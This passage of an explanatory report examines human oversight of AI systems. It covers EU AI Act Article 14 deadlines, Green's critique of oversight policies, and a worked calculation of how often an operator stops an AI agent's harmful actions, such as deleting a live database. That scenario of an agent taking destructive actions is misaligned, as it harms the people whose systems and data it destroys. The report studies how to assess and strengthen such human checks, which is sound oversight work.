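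For some decisions, a hit rate is of little use because people may not agree on what the operator should have caught. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment system that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum that the provider has chosen for fairness. An overseer might still judge the process fair, and European discrimination law doesn't bind the overseer to the provider's minimum. A hit rate is much more useful for an agent that might delete a live database, since nearly everyone would agree that the operator should stop it.

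### When the rules apply

Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by Annex I now begin on 2 August 2028. The reason given in the regulation is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

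Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. An employer could therefore use an older recruitment system for years without having to meet Article 14.

The amendments narrowed the scope of Article 14 without changing its wording. The Commission may limit the oversight duties for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. AI in machinery now falls under separate machinery rules, to which the Commission must add corresponding requirements by August 2028.

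A technical standard may influence companies more than the Act's wording does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects for which it has requested standards, and providers who follow an approved standard can be presumed to comply with the law. DIN, the German standards body, lists the draft as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the public could comment on it until 7 October 2026. If the final standard includes a test of operators, many providers will run one, because that will be the easiest way to show compliance.

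### Whether a weak human check is better than none

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human overseer instead of fixing the algorithm or deciding not to use it. Officials and vendors can also blame the overseer when something goes wrong.

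Green thinks better training or clearer explanations would not be enough. Green would first require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, then let the public review that case. This would put the burden of proof on the agency, just as it should be on a chemical plant that claims a tenfold credit.

The Tempe crash fits part of the argument, since investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but they also found that Uber had contributed, so the operator didn't take all the blame. The claim about legitimacy is harder to test. A survey of policies can show that they lack safeguards, but not how many flawed systems agencies would have abandoned if they couldn't have used human oversight to justify them.

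One reason to keep a person is accountability. Unlike a classifier, someone with the authority to stop a system can be asked to explain why they didn't. Holding them accountable is fair only if they had the time and information to decide well, and a reviewer with five seconds per prompt mainly gives the company someone to blame.

People affected by a decision may also need somebody who can listen to them and change it. European data-protection law already gives them a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. Reviewing complaints is easier than watching for rare errors, because the complaint identifies what may be wrong and a larger share of the cases probably contain an error. But reviewers still need enough time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises a discussion of Gmail account bans in which Green told the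 Financial Times that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule".

The strongest safety reason for having a human fallback is that people sometimes notice problems no designer foresaw. Grigorev cancelled the first job because the list of new resources looked too long, although he had no instructions to check its length. A company can't measure in advance how often its operators will do this.

All three reasons support keeping a person, but none justifies lowering the estimated risk. A company can employ an operator for accountability and to handle unforeseen cases, while assuming in its risk assessment that the operator stops nothing. Green's objection would then be much weaker, since the operator would no longer make a dangerous system look acceptable.

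### Ten harmful actions in six months

A worked example shows how much credit an operator might earn and what a company should improve first. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions the agent attempts in six months | 10 |
| Chance that the system escalates a harmful action | 95% |
| Chance that the operator is present | 95% |
| Chance that the operator judges rightly | 90%, or 30% for an operator who has stopped reading closely |
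| Chance that the operator acts in time | 90% |
| What happens to a held request that nobody answers | It expires, and the action never runs |

If the agent carries on while it waits for an answer, the operator averts a harmful action only when all four factors go right. That happens for 73% of harmful actions, as in the first section, or about seven of the ten. If the chance of correct judgement is 30%, the share falls to 24%, or between two and three of the ten.

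Now suppose the system holds every escalated action until somebody approves it. An escalated action can then do harm only if the operator is present and wrongly approves it. The share averted is

0.95 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.86

for the careful operator and

0.95 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.70) = 0.32

for the careless one. The earlier calculation for held actions assumed that an absent operator would come back and answer later. That would make almost no difference to the 86% but would lower the 32% to 28.5%, because the careless operator would approve most of the waiting requests too.

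The next table shows the share of harmful actions that would be averted if the company made one factor perfect and left the others unchanged.

| Factor made perfect | No hold, judgement 90% | No hold, judgement 30% | Hold, judgement 90% | Hold, judgement 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 24% | 86% | 32% |
| Escalation | 77% | 26% | 91% | 34% |
| Presence | 77% | 26% | 86% | 29% |
| Judgement | 81% | 81% | 95% | 95% |
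| Acting in time | 81% | 27% | 86% | 32% |

For the careful operator, the hold does more than perfecting any single factor would. It is also fairly cheap, so a company should start there if its agent's actions can safely wait. (Perfect presence makes the held results slightly worse only because an absent operator can't approve anything. Harmless requests would expire as well, so absence is no way to run a business.)

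With the careless operator, the outcome depends mostly on judgement. The hold raises the share averted from 24% to 32%, and raising right judgement from 30% to 40% would achieve the same without a hold. Spending on faster alarms and better attendance would achieve very little. A company therefore needs to measure judgement before it spends much on the other factors. It can't use the log to tell the two operators apart, because both approve nearly everything.

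None of the four arrangements justifies a tenfold safety credit, which would require averting 90% of harmful actions. The careful operator reduces the risk by a factor of 3.7 without the hold and 7.1 with it, and the careless operator by 1.3 and 1.5. Without the hold, even an operator with perfect judgement would reduce the risk by a factor of only 5.3, because they would sometimes be away or late. With the hold, the operator would have to judge about 94.5% of harmful requests correctly to reduce the risk tenfold.

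Even 86% leaves a good deal of risk. If the ten outcomes are independent, the chance of averting all ten is 22%, so at least one harmful action would get through in 78% of six-month periods. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the action does. A company with a tested backup might accept losing a database for an afternoon, but a company without one should not rely on this operator.

### What an assessor should ask for

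An assessor who has to decide how much credit an operator deserves should ask the company for:

- the share of known harmful actions that the system escalates, from a test on realistic cases
- recent results from planted tests, with the number of tests and separate figures for night shifts and long-serving operators
- how often the same operators refuse harmless actions
- all response times, including the slowest ones and the requests that nobody answered
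- a demonstration of what the system does when the operator is away, and when a hundred requests arrive at once
- the protections that remain if the operator approves the wrong action, with evidence that the same fault can't disable them too
- the credit the company claims, the calculation behind it, and the changes to the model, its access or the staff that would require new tests
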